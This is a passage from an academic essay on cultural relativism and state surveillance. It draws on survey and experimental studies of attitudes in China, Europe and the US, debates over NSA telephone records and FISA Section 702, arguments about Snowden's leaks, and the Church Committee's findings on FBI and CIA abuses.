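Trust in government is a factor in nearly every study. Kostka combined three surveys from the same four countries to study "digital doubters", people who clearly disapprove of government-promoted technologies such as facial recognition and contact-tracing apps. Doubters made up as much as 10% of respondents in China, about 20% in the United States and the United Kingdom, and 30% in Germany. People who trusted their government less were more likely to be doubters. In a comparison of Australia, usually considered individualist, and Sri Lanka, usually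 considered collectivist, trust in government raised acceptance of surveillance in both countries.

*Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* reports that focus group participants in the United Kingdom, Australia and China seemed confident that their own government would use the technology responsibly and worried about governments they trusted less. A British participant called its use in China "absolutely petrifying". All three groups seem to apply the same principle, that good governments may use facial recognition and bad ones may not, but they disagree about which governments are good. They cannot all be right about that, and loyalty to one's own country is an obvious source of error.

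A relativist may reply that trust is a product of culture. If children in the defender's country learn that rulers are like parents, they will trust the security service as adults, and a researcher who treats trust and culture as competing explanations will underestimate the influence of culture. This is partly right, but trusting the security service includes expecting it to behave well, and that expectation can be false. To the extent that culture affects views of surveillance through trust, it gives people different beliefs about officials, which they can hold while sharing a moral framework.

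Low opposition may also have nothing to do with trust or approval. A second study of the four countries, *Under big brother's watchful eye* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2023), found that privacy concerns were the strongest influence on attitudes in every country, including China. According to Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society's acceptance of biometric surveillance*, the researchers were surprised by how much Chinese interviewees emphasized personal privacy. Many sounded helpless or resigned, and one said that the information had already leaked before facial recognition arrived. People who have given up on privacy may tell a pollster that they accept surveillance without thinking it is right.

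Kostka reports that large protests forced the city of Suzhou to drop a "civility code", part of its social credit system, within days of promoting it. By Brey's behavioural test, this is also evidence that some Chinese citizens think there are limits to what the state may monitor or score, whatever the traditional meaning of *yinsi*.

### What a history of surveillance does to people

The evidence conflicts on whether people who have lived under a secret police fear surveillance more than others do. If they do, much of what looks like cultural difference would come from memories of that experience, and would fade as generations pass.

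Across the 19 European countries in the 2016 International Social Survey Programme, support for government surveillance was lower in post-communist countries than in western and northern Europe. Respondents who thought more politicians were corrupt also tended to support it less. But the 29-country comparison found no significant relationship between a communist past and acceptance of surveillance. In the 2019 facial recognition survey, East Germans were slightly more accepting than West Germans, by 40% to 37%. The difference may be due to chance, since the sample included only 172 East Germans outside Berlin, but the survey gives no sign of a lasting fear of the Stasi's methods.

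In *The Surveillance Survival Paradox*, Kalmus, Figueiras and Bolin (2025) compared Estonia, which was under Soviet rule until 1991, Portugal, which was a right-wing dictatorship until 1974, and Sweden, which has long been a liberal democracy. They surveyed 3,221 internet users from two generations, born in 1946–1953 and 1988–1995, and interviewed 71 people.

Older people's experiences reflected these histories. Among them, 56% of Estonians and 51% of Portuguese said they knew or had heard of someone who had hidden political or religious activities to avoid trouble, compared with 21% of Swedes. Such experiences did not predict attitudes to present-day surveillance in any of the countries, but age did, in much the same way in each. Older people were more tolerant of state surveillance, while younger people were more tolerant of companies that collect their data. People with more trust in institutions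 or more deference to authority also tended to be more tolerant of state surveillance.

In the interviews, several Estonians who had suffered most under Soviet surveillance were the most relaxed about surveillance today. One of the most dismissive had been forbidden to leave the Soviet Union for seven years. Kalmus and colleagues suggest that people who survived a dangerous regime find the present one harmless by comparison. They offer this only as a hypothesis, and their sample is limited to three European countries and excludes people who stay offline. The Estonians' relaxed attitude may also be a reasonable response to a government that is now much less dangerous.

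These findings count against explaining attitudes to surveillance by national tradition. Older Estonians and older Swedes grew up under very different governments, but their views on state surveillance differ from those of their younger compatriots in a similar way. If a 30-year-old critic of surveillance and a 75-year-old defender of it come from different countries, their ages may explain as much of their disagreement as their nationalities do.

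### Cultures are not uniform blocks

Much research on privacy and culture uses a scale developed by Geert Hofstede, who scored whole countries as more or less individualist. Critics object that he treated each country as having a single culture and ignored the diversity within it. It is also a mistake to infer a particular citizen's views from a country's average. A defender of state surveillance may not be a collectivist, even if the average person in their country is.

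Kao and Sapp (2022), in *The effect of cultural values and institutional trust on public perceptions*, avoided this mistake by measuring individualism and collectivism in individuals. They asked 2,202 Americans how far they agreed, for example, that the government interferes too much in everyday life, or that it should limit people's choices for the good of society. Each participant then considered government monitoring for either local law enforcement, public health or homeland security.

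People's scores for individualism and collectivism were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.11 on a scale where 1 means the scores rise together perfectly. Many Americans evidently hold some of both views. This complicates Wong's contrast between rights-centred and relationship-centred moralities, if we take it to describe individuals, because one person may reason in either way depending on the question.

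Collectivists were more likely to support surveillance, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.52 depending on its purpose. Individualism was nearly unrelated to support for law enforcement and homeland security uses. Support correlated much more strongly with trust, at 0.83 to 0.87. But Kao and Sapp measured trust by asking whether people trusted agencies to use surveillance for that same purpose, and it would be odd to say yes and then oppose it. The trust figures therefore exaggerate how much general trust in government explains support. The results still show that Americans differ among themselves in the values that are supposed to separate East from West.

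By the 2019 figures for government use of facial recognition, a randomly chosen Chinese respondent and a randomly chosen American one have a 50% chance of agreeing, meaning that both accept it or neither does. The chance is also 50% for two Chinese respondents, and it is 53% for two Americans. Knowing that two people come from different countries therefore tells us almost nothing about whether they will agree. Even on general acceptance, where China and Germany are 29 percentage points apart, the chance of agreement is 46% for a Chinese and a German respondent and 53% to 56% for two people from the same country.

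This calculation counts neutral respondents as not accepting the technology, and the result would change if Chinese respondents were hiding strong opposition or if people offline thought very differently. It also compares only verdicts, and people may reach the same verdict for different reasons. Still, it suggests that a government that cites national culture to defend a programme speaks for only some of its citizens.

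The type of surveillance may matter more than the country. On average across the 19 European countries, about 69% of respondents thought governments should have the right to tap telephones and 68% supported video surveillance, but only 34% supported monitoring the internet. In the 29-country comparison, more than half of the variation was between each person's two answers. Some of this is probably due to carelessness or chance, but much of the disagreement about surveillance seems to depend on which programme people have in mind.

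### How much descriptive relativism survives

The evidence on surveillance does not support descriptive relativism in its full strength, on which differences between moral frameworks far outweigh any agreements.

Countries differ, sometimes by 20 or 30 percentage points, and the 50-country analysis suggests that culture is one of the reasons. But the same considerations usually affect opinion in the same direction. In all four countries of the 2019 survey, people were less likely to accept facial recognition if they expected it to violate privacy, and more likely to accept it if they thought it more reliable than other ways of identifying someone. If Chinese respondents did not value privacy, the threat to it should have made no difference to them. The countries seem to share these values but differ over how much weight to give them, or over how much privacy a given technology takes away.

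A defender of descriptive relativism can object that surveys are the wrong instrument because they record whether people accept a policy but little about their reasons. A German might oppose the call-records programme as an insult to each person's dignity, while a Thai villager might oppose it because it sets neighbours against one another. A survey would count them as agreeing, although their frameworks differ and they might disagree about the next programme. Brey looks for this kind of difference between traditions. It may well exist among philosophers and religious teachers even if ordinary people's opinions do not differ in the same way.

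The objection is fair, but surveys can also make people look further apart than they are, as when a Swede and a Turk respond differently to "national security" because they have different governments. To find out which error is larger, researchers would have to ask people from several cultures about a programme whose benefits and risks they all agree on, and none of these surveys did that.

This leaves a modest form of descriptive relativism, on which cultures justify privacy differently and probably give it somewhat different weight, especially when it conflicts with the good of the group. These differences are enough to make the critic and the defender believable. They give little reason to treat the dispute as one between cultures, because a defender of the programme could easily find a critic in the same town. Such disagreement within a culture need not trouble a relativist like Prinz,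 who holds that moral truth depends on each person's sentiments. It is a greater problem for anyone who says that a surveillance programme is right in one country because "we" approve of it there.

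## How much of the disagreement rests on beliefs about threats and agencies

Suppose, using invented figures, that three people must decide whether to support the call-records programme. The defender and the critic would each accept it if it saved at least 20 lives a year, but they disagree about it because the defender expects it to save 60 and the critic expects it to save 2. If both learned the true figure, they would agree, whatever it was. The third person, a stricter critic, demands at least 200 lives a year, although all three hold the same beliefs about how likely officials are to misuse the records. If they all learned that the programme saved 60 lives a year, the stricter critic would still reject it and the other two would accept it.

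| Lives the programme really saves each year | Defender (demands 20) | Critic (demands 20) | Stricter critic (demands 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 60 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 250 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Before anyone knows how many lives the programme saves, both critics oppose it, and a survey would count them as agreeing. Once everyone knows the number, their different moral frameworks lead to different verdicts only if it is at least 20 but less than 200. Outside that range, all three would agree about the programme, even though the stricter critic gives privacy more weight.

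In real disputes, a high demand may depend on beliefs. Suppose someone thinks the loss of privacy is as bad as 20 deaths a year. They also see a one-in-ten chance each year that the government will use the records to crush its opponents, which they think would be as bad as 1,800 deaths. They will demand 20 + 0.1 × 1,800 = 200 lives a year, just like the stricter critic. But if they came to believe that the safeguards made such abuse impossible, they would demand only 20. To find out how far their values differ from the defender's, one would have to ask both how much safety they want in return for their privacy and what they believe about the government.

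### Experiments that change what people believe

Researchers can test how beliefs influence opinions by giving some people a piece of information and comparing their views with those of similar people who did not receive it. Several such experiments concern China's social credit system, which almost 80% of citizens support in Chinese opinion surveys.

*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) describes an experiment with 750 students at three Chinese universities. One group learned that China's social credit system helps to keep social order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who caused an accident. Another learned that the system can punish a citizen for criticising the government. A third group learned both, and a control group learned neither. According to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit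 System*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, average support was 7.5 out of 10, and learning about the repressive use lowered it by 12%. Learning about the system's role in keeping social order did not raise support.

Some of the students had apparently approved of the system because they did not know what it could do. If they had thought the state entitled to punish its critics, the news that it does so should not have reduced their support. The news had a larger effect on students who got their information only from state media, which is not surprising, since only one of the 646 state media reports that the researchers examined mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence. But a 12% fall from 7.5 is less than one point, so most of the support remained. The remaining supporters may have valued order more than the freedom to criticise, or they may have believed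 that such punishments were rare. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

People may also respond to a message's tone rather than its facts. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, tested this with 1,600 people in China, some of whom saw the system presented as Western media present it. This hostile framing lowered support among participants who had been told that the system monitors social behaviour, but not among those who thought it monitored financial behaviour. Its effect therefore depended on what people thought the state was watching.

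In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka (2025) went on to study emotions, giving 4,507 people in China information about eight kinds of digital surveillance and censorship and conducting 50 interviews. Learning about the repressive side of these practices slightly strengthened negative emotions, greatly weakened positive ones and reduced support. Prinz could say that the information changed people's sentiments, and with them what was right by their standards. An objectivist could say that it helped people notice a wrong they had overlooked. Neither interpretation fits very well with the finding that the effects were strongest when people thought the measures were aimed at them personally. Someone who objects to surveillance only when it targets them may have discovered a personal interest without changing their moral view.

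Attitudes also worsened much more when Guo and Kostka asked about hypothetical cases than about real ones. People may have hidden their opinion of what their government actually does, in which case the experiment underestimates the effect of information. Or they may have found reasons to accept what they could not change. That would mean some people explain away facts that would weaken their approval, so telling them more may not end a factual dispute.

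All three experiments took place in China, and they mostly tested whether bad news about surveillance reduces support for it. Whether good news increases support matters just as much for the call-records case, because the critic is supposed to change sides on learning that the programme saves lives. The students' indifference to the example of the drunk driver is not good evidence that people like the critic would refuse to change sides, because most of the students already supported the system and had probably heard about its benefits many times.

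### Trust in agencies and fear of terrorism

In Europe, people's attitudes to surveillance are related to their beliefs about the security agencies that carry it out. Degli Esposti, Ball and Dibb (2021), in *What's in it for us?*, used data from nine EU countries on three technologies: cameras that detect suspicious behaviour automatically, smartphone tracking, and deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic. They divided trust in an agency into beliefs about its benevolence (whether it acts in the community's interests), competence (whether it does its job well) and integrity (whether it follows acceptable moral values). People who thought the agencies benevolent were more willing to accept all three technologies. Beliefs about competence and integrity also mattered for smartphone tracking and deep packet inspection, which people saw as posing greater risks to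 their data.

Competence is a matter of fact, and benevolence mostly is too. Integrity is harder to classify, because the researchers define it partly as sharing the citizen's views about right and wrong. Two people with different moral frameworks could agree about everything an agency does and still disagree about its integrity. Some of what surveys record as distrust may therefore be moral disagreement. Those who opposed the two riskier technologies were particularly concerned about integrity, so many critics' distrust may be of this kind.

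Degli Esposti and colleagues also doubt that people trade privacy for security in the way the example of the three people assumes. Earlier studies suggest that the public expects a security measure to provide both. Someone who expects both may have no particular number of lives in mind, and may reject the call-records programme because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that a competent agency could protect everyone without it.

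Beliefs about the threat vary as well. *Terrorism as a threat* (Poushter, Fagan and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys in 25 countries. In the median country, 69% of adults called terrorism a major threat. The median was 79% among middle-income countries and 60% among high-income ones. But differences within a country can be larger. In Australia, 47% of people on the right called terrorism a major threat, compared with 20% on the left, and in Canada the figures were 49% and 28%. In the United States, 75% of people aged 50 or over saw a major threat, compared with 44% of those under 35. This may help explain why older people often tolerate state surveillance more.

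Left and right may describe the threat of terrorism differently without that difference explaining their disagreement about surveillance. Two Australians could expect the same number of attacks but disagree about how many make the threat "major", which is partly a question of values. Political loyalty may also shape how people describe the threat. If someone calls terrorism a major threat because they already want a powerful security service, better information about terrorism might change their description of the threat without changing their view of the service.

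### What official reviews have found

The US National Security Agency's telephone records programme, which ended in 2015, closely resembled the defender's. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch, studied it with access to classified documents. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine 2014), the board chairman's testimony to Congress, describes the programme. The agency began collecting the records in late 2001 on the president's authority alone, and from May 2006 it had approval under Section 215 of the Patriot Act from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. Analysts could search for a number only after one of 22 officials had found a reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. They could then retrieve the records of all the number's contacts, those contacts' contacts, and the contacts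 of those in turn. If each number had a hundred contacts and none overlapped, a search would cover about a million numbers.

The board reported in January 2014 that the programme had shown "minimal value in safeguarding the nation from terrorism". It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A month earlier, a review group appointed by President Obama had concluded that the records were not essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could readily have obtained the useful ones in time through conventional orders. These findings bear on Thomsen's test, which counts in a programme's favour only what would not have happened without it.

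The board's study also gave no support to people who opposed the programme because they expected officials to use it against political opponents. Medine reported that the board had found no evidence of bad faith or misconduct by anyone involved. The board attributed repeated breaches of the rules to the programme's complexity and size. It nevertheless concluded that the programme was unlawful, partly because Section 215 required the records to be "relevant" to an investigation, and the records of nearly every call in the country could not all be relevant. Two of the five members, who had studied the same secret evidence as the others, rejected two of the report's twelve recommendations and some of its analysis.

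David Anderson's 2016 review of Britain's bulk powers was more favourable to bulk collection. It found a proven operational case for three of the powers, including the bulk acquisition of communications data, and a distinct but unproven case for a fourth, the bulk hacking of devices. Searches of the American records had started from only about 300 telephone numbers, while MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use its data in 2015. Britain also kept the records for one year instead of five. Frequent use does not prove that a programme saves lives, and Anderson was not asked whether the powers were proportionate. But his findings are a reason not to assume that all bulk collection fails because one American programme did.

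The US debate now concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which agencies collect the communications of selected foreigners abroad. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The board said in 2014 and 2023 that this is not bulk collection, because the agencies choose each target individually. Evidence that Section 702 works is therefore not evidence that the call-records programme would work. But the agencies also collect Americans' communications with the targets, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that a target need not be suspected of wrongdoing.

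In 2023, the board agreed that Section 702 was valuable but divided sharply over how to limit it. Tucker reported that its three-member Democratic majority wanted agencies to get court approval before reviewing Americans' communications. Biden administration officials warned that this could slow urgent investigations. The two sides may have disagreed about how much delay the courts would cause, or about how much delay is worth accepting to protect privacy.

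### The argument over Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the agencies have continued to collect communications because, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the surveillance court had in March approved the programme's rules for another year. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. If collection had stopped in June, the lapse might have provided some evidence of what happens without the programme.

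Supporters want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that a Republican senator planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. By 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. Opponents want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' communications. In *The 702 Ultimatum*, Guariglia (2026) opposed any renewal without this requirement.

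Supporters rely partly on PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which its staff published in April. The staff conclude that the programme makes the country safer. They report, for example, that it helped to uncover a plot to attack a concert in Europe, and that European police then arrested the plotters. They also report that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained information from Section 702. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) treats the report's conclusions as a strong case for renewal.

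The concert plot is the more relevant kind of evidence, although the public cannot check whether the police would have found the plotters anyway. The 63% figure shows that officials use the programme heavily, but not how often a life depended on the information or whether another source could have supplied it. Schneier and Cohn's *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (2026) objects more generally that the security agencies have never published a full cost-benefit analysis of mass surveillance, and that the successes they cite regularly fail to hold up under scrutiny.

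The two sides can even draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers. The FBI searched the Section 702 data for information about Americans 57,094 times in 2023, 5,518 times in 2024 and 7,413 times in 2025. Supporters can point to the 87% fall since 2023, and critics to the 34% rise from 2024 to 2025. The staff think the long-term fall suggests that reforms have deterred unnecessary searches, but they also worry that agents who fear punishment for mistakes may be avoiding necessary ones. To decide between these interpretations, one would need to know which searches agents did not make and what those searches would have revealed.

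The authority of the staff report is also disputed. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that the government removed all but one of the board's members in 2025, and the report acknowledges that no quorum of the board has voted on it. A commentary from the Cato Institute (2026) calls the report a solo publication by the remaining member. Its findings may still be true, but the lack of a quorum makes them less persuasive than those of the 2014 report on telephone records, in which a full board reached a conclusion that the agencies did not want.

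Beliefs about who is in charge also matter. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) describes how Democratic support for Section 702 collapsed, though not permanently, after President Trump chose a loyalist mortgage official, Bill Pulte, to lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. These politicians probably changed their estimate of how the government would use its powers, or saw a political advantage in opposing the president, since it is unlikely that so many changed their basic values in a few weeks.

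### Why secrecy keeps the facts in dispute

Citizens who disagree about the facts of a surveillance programme usually cannot look them up. *Against Moral Absolutism* (Sagar, 2015) examines what this implies for Edward Snowden's leaks and for Glenn Greenwald, a journalist who published them.

Sagar starts from the premise that surveillance of communications is a legitimate activity for a liberal democracy. He thinks Greenwald exaggerates its harms, and argues that government surveillance of Martin Luther King and of the movement against the Vietnam War did not stop either from succeeding. But he accepts that officials may use surveillance against their opponents, or invade people's privacy for no good reason. Citizens normally can't tell whether this is happening without knowing the details of a programme, which the state keeps secret. Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, once said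 that a programme had been extremely helpful in preventing attacks. He said he could not give public examples because it was classified, so citizens had no way of knowing whether his claim was true.

One remedy would be to publish everything, but Sagar thinks this would teach people under surveillance how to avoid it. The usual alternative is to let legislators or judges examine the secrets on the public's behalf. However, they depend on the executive for information and expertise. An independent panel would not solve the problem either, because its decisions would also be secret and citizens would have no more reason to trust it than to trust the president. Critics call the surveillance court a rubber stamp because it rarely refuses an application. Sagar replies that the court may approve so many because the applications are good, and that outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

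Because oversight can fail, Sagar thinks an employee may sometimes be justified in leaking secrets. The leak must expose an abuse of public authority, by which he means a violation of the law, and the employee must have clear and convincing evidence of it. The leak must not burden national security disproportionately, and it should reveal no more than legislators and citizens need to do their part. A troubled conscience is not enough, because the employee volunteered to keep the secrets and can resign, and because other citizens, who never authorised the leak, will bear the danger.

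Sagar argues that Snowden and Greenwald failed to meet these conditions in three ways. They had no evidence of abuse, because all three branches of government had approved the programmes. They revealed too much, including methods of foreign surveillance that had little to do with Americans' privacy. Greenwald also pressed the *Guardian* to publish without first hearing the government's objections. Sagar concludes that they treated privacy and transparency as overriding all other considerations, which is a form of moral absolutism.

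Scheuerman (2015), in *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"*, replies that this misrepresents Snowden, whose main complaint was that the programmes were illegal. Snowden has turned out to have a good case on telephone records. The oversight board found in 2014 that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and a federal appeals court rejected the government's interpretation of the law in 2015. Sagar could answer that Snowden lacked clear evidence of this in 2013, when the surveillance court had approved the programme. But then his conditions would forbid an employee to expose an unlawful programme that a secret court had approved by mistake, even though the public is least likely to learn of such a programme any other way. Sagar's other two objections do not depend on whether the telephone programme was lawful, and Scheuerman's reply does little to answer them.

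The leaks also affected what people could know about the programme's value. Thirteen senators asked the oversight board to investigate only after newspapers had published Snowden's documents, so without the leaks the board might never have publicly reported that the telephone records had hardly helped. But the leaks may have done harm that nobody can measure. As Sagar points out, the NSA has little reason to announce which plots it can no longer follow.

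Secrecy can keep a dispute alive even when an agency publishes a report. Suppose the defender and the critic each think there is a 50% chance that a secret programme works, and the agency then reports that it does. The defender thinks such a report would appear 90% of the time if the programme worked and 20% if it did not, so the defender should now be 82% confident that it works. The critic thinks officials would publish a favourable report 90% of the time in either case, so the critic should remain at 50%. Neither has reasoned badly, and they differ because of their beliefs about how honest the officials are, not because of their values. Officials' honesty is also a question of fact that secrecy makes hard to answer.

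### How much proof is enough

People who agree about the evidence may still disagree about how much is needed to justify a surveillance programme. Schneier and Cohn expect the government to show that mass surveillance has stopped attacks that other methods could not have stopped. Sagar is more willing to give the government the benefit of the doubt. He points out that terrorists whose plots have been amateurish so far may learn to do greater harm.

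Such differences need not come from different theories of evidence. Suppose a programme either works and saves 60 lives a year, or does not work and saves none. In either case, it costs as much in privacy as 20 deaths would. If p is the probability that it works, it is worth having, on average, when

60p ≥ 20,

which means that p must be at least one third. Someone who thinks the loss of privacy is as bad as 50 deaths will require p to be at least five sixths. The first person will accept the programme even if it probably doesn't work, while the second wants to be fairly sure that it does. Each might accuse the other of being careless with evidence, but they could agree about every piece of it. They disagree about which mistake would be worse: running a useless programme or rejecting a useful one.

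Some disagreements about the size of a risk are also about how bad the harm would be. Greenwald argued that politicians exaggerate terrorism because an American is less likely to die in an attack than to be struck by lightning. Sagar replied that choosing to cycle in heavy traffic is different from being unexpectedly blown up on the way to work. That difference might make a death from terrorism worse than one from cycling, but not worse than one from lightning, which nobody chooses either. Sagar could add that terrorists intend to kill and may learn from failure, and that attacks may be rare partly because surveillance prevents some of them. Whether surveillance prevents attacks is a factual question, but whether it is worse to be killed intentionally than by accident is a moral one.

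People may also differ in how cautious they are. One programme might save 20 people every year, and another might prevent one attack each century that would have killed 2,000. Both save 20 lives a year on average, but some people will think it more important to prevent the catastrophe, and philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to give it extra weight. But caution doesn't clearly favour surveillance. It would also be a catastrophe if a tyrant came to power and inherited a record of everyone's calls, so a cautious person must decide whether to fear that more than a large attack.

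### Whether irreducible disagreement returns

Philosophers sometimes call a disagreement deep when the parties also differ about what counts as evidence or how much is enough. If the critic and the defender disagree in this way, facts may seem unable to settle their dispute.

Whether the critic and the defender would still disagree if they had the same facts depends on what "the same facts" means. If they knew the whole truth, including which attacks would have happened without the programme and what future governments would do with the records, they would not need a standard of proof or an attitude to risk. They could then disagree only about something like whether the programme must save 20 lives or 200 to be justified. But governments have to decide without such knowledge. If having the same facts means only having the same evidence, the critic and the defender may disagree for ever without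 either reasoning badly.

When this happens because they rank the two possible mistakes differently, the disagreement is moral and may well be irreducible. But it adds little to the case for relativism, because the same kind of difference already divides the stricter critic from the other two. Differences in caution are similar if reason permits more than one attitude to risk. In both cases, people can at least check whether they are consistent. The defender could ask whether the same weak evidence would be enough if a party they feared ran the programme. The critic could ask whether they demand as much proof before accepting how the police or the health service handle personal data. Some people will change their standard as a result, and others will find that they were already applying it consistently.

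The disagreement may instead come from how much each of them trusted the state before seeing any evidence. Some philosophers think that two people with different prior expectations can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If so, the critic and the defender might never agree about whether officials are honest. This would be a factual disagreement, though it leads to a moral one. Its persistence would not show that the truth about officials is relative to culture, just as historians may never agree about whether a dead minister lied without the truth depending on their cultures.

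## Whether relativism leaves room to judge an institution

Even if everyone knew all the facts about a surveillance agency, including whose letters it opened, which attacks it stopped and whose careers it ruined, somebody would still have to judge whether it had acted wrongly. Critics of relativism doubt that a relativist can make this judgment, because relativism seems to imply that an agency does nothing wrong when it follows its society's standards.

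### Three things relativism is said to forbid

The best-known version of this charge is in a textbook chapter by the philosopher James Rachels, later revised by his son Stuart. In *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, Rachels and Rachels (2019) take relativism to mean that a society's moral code determines what is right within it. They draw three consequences from this view and find each unacceptable.

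One consequence of relativism is that we could no longer call another society's customs worse than our own. Rachels and Rachels give the example of the Chinese troops who killed peaceful protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. If relativism were true, we could not say that this was wrong, or even that respecting free speech is better, since a comparison needs a common standard. A West German who learned in 1985 that the East German Stasi was opening letters would be in the same position.

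Citizens would also be unable to criticise their own society's code. A woman in India who wonders whether the caste system is right would only have to check whether it conforms to her society's code. An American who wondered in 1965 whether the FBI should plant microphones in a preacher's hotel room could likewise settle the question by finding out what American society accepted.

Finally, moral progress would be hard to make sense of if relativism were true. Most people think women's legal position has improved since the nineteenth century, but the old rules conformed to the standards of their time. Rachels and Rachels allow that a relativist can recognise one kind of improvement, in which a society comes closer to its own ideals, but they write that no one "may challenge the ideals themselves."

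The charge is especially hard to answer in the case of an agency employee. A citizen who dislikes the code can campaign to change it, but an employee has to decide today whether to copy the letter on the desk. If copying it is right under the code, an employee who believes it is wrong is mistaken, however strong that belief.

Relativists could accept these consequences, but most deny that relativism implies them. They have some reason to, because Rachels and Rachels define relativism narrowly. On their account, a culture's norms hold within its own borders, so German soldiers who entered Poland in 1939 became bound by Polish norms. This is close to agent relativism, which judges people by the standards of their own society, and many relativists reject both views.

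### Replies open to a relativist

Appraiser relativists go by the standards of the person judging, so they can condemn practices that other societies accept, such as the blackmail of peaceful dissidents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an "ethnocentric" position, a term it takes from the philosopher Richard Rorty. A West German relativist who valued freedom could condemn the Stasi, but might have no argument to offer a Stasi officer who did not value it.

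This reply helps the outsider more than the citizen. If "the standards of the person judging" means the standards of that person's society, an East German has to judge the Stasi by East German standards. If those standards approved of the Stasi, a West German could truly say that it was wrong, but an East German whose letters it read could not. Appraiser relativists can avoid this result by letting people judge by standards that their society does not share. The dissident can then be right, but moral truth no longer depends on culture.

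Another reply is that a society can be wrong about its own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what people think their moral code requires from what its fundamental standards would warrant. If moral truth depends on the latter, there may be moral truths that nobody in the society has noticed. A nation could approve of a surveillance programme that its own fundamental standards forbid, and the employee who refuses to copy letters might be the only person there who understands what those standards require.

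The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a weak defence, because the most important self-criticism often demands new ideals. The American and French revolutionaries, for example, did more than ask their rulers to live up to the old ones. The objection is fair, but the strength of the defence also depends on the ideals a society already has. These differed greatly between the United States and East Germany, although both had agencies that secretly opened people's mail.

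### How the Church Committee judged American agencies

In 1975 and 1976, a US Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated US intelligence agencies. According to the Senate's account, the committee identified abuses at the CIA, the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service and the National Security Agency, including programmes the public had never heard of.

The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes the scale of domestic surveillance in the United States. Between 1953 and 1973, the CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters and compiled a computerised index of almost one and a half million names. The FBI had over 500,000 domestic intelligence files at its headquarters alone. It investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years, although a report from the first year had said that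 the group tended to "steer clear of Communist activities". It also sent Martin Luther King a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms. King understood the accompanying note as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself.

The Church Committee concluded that "properly controlled and lawful intelligence is vital to the nation's interest", according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. But it objected that the agencies had exceeded the limits set by the country's "Constitution, laws, and traditions". It found that the National Security Agency had broken a 1934 communications law by obtaining millions of Americans' telegrams, and that some of the FBI's electronic surveillance had violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches.

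This was largely internal criticism, which judges an institution by standards that it or its society already accepts. A relativist can make all of this criticism, because the standards don't have to apply to any other country. Even the officials responsible accepted some of these standards. In 1970, the heads of the CIA and the FBI signed a document for President Nixon that acknowledged that opening mail was illegal but proposed doing it anyway.

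An FBI employee who objected to opening mail could therefore have been right even if moral objectivism is false. But the agency did little to encourage its employees to object. The man who had run its intelligence division for ten years testified that "never once did I hear anybody, including myself, raise the question" of whether their actions were lawful or moral. He explained that they were "just naturally pragmatic".

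The Committee may have thought that these standards mattered for reasons beyond their being American. It called many of the FBI's tactics, including anonymous letters meant to destroy people's marriages, "indisputably degrading to a free society". Its members would probably have condemned those letters even if American tradition had approved of them. But a public inquiry has good reason to cite the Constitution whatever its members think about metaethics, because more people will then accept its conclusions. The Committee's way of arguing is therefore poor evidence for either relativism or objectivism.

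A relativist also has to decide what American traditions are. The Committee recounts that a law of 1798 made it a crime to criticise the government, and that the authorities detained 120,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's permitted agencies to gather political intelligence, and some encouraged it. One could conclude that watching and punishing dissenters in frightening times is an American tradition.

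The Committee relied instead on past warnings, such as that of Harlan Fiske Stone, who said as attorney general in 1924 that a secret police could become a menace to free government. Relativists who agree with the Committee need a reason to treat Stone's warning as the tradition and the detentions as a lapse from it. They could cite the United States' later apology for the detentions. But the apology might reflect a change in American standards, in which case it would not be evidence that the detentions were wrong by the standards of the 1940s.

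The investigation led to reforms. According to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021), the House of Representatives set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1977. A year later, Congress required agencies to get permission from a special court before putting American citizens under surveillance. Congress had a committee to oversee the agencies before the reforms, but Church remarked that "the watchdog committee never really watched the dog". A relativist can call the reforms progress in the sense that Rachels and Rachels allow, because they brought the agencies closer to ideals that most Americans already professed.

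### What East German standards allowed

The Stasi is harder for a relativist to criticise, because it served the official values of its state. According to *Introduction*, a summary by Germany's federal archives (the Bundesarchiv), the Stasi answered only to the leadership of the ruling Socialist Unity Party and had about 91,000 full-time employees by 1989. It secretly spread rumours that destroyed people's friendships and careers, and the victims often did not know why.

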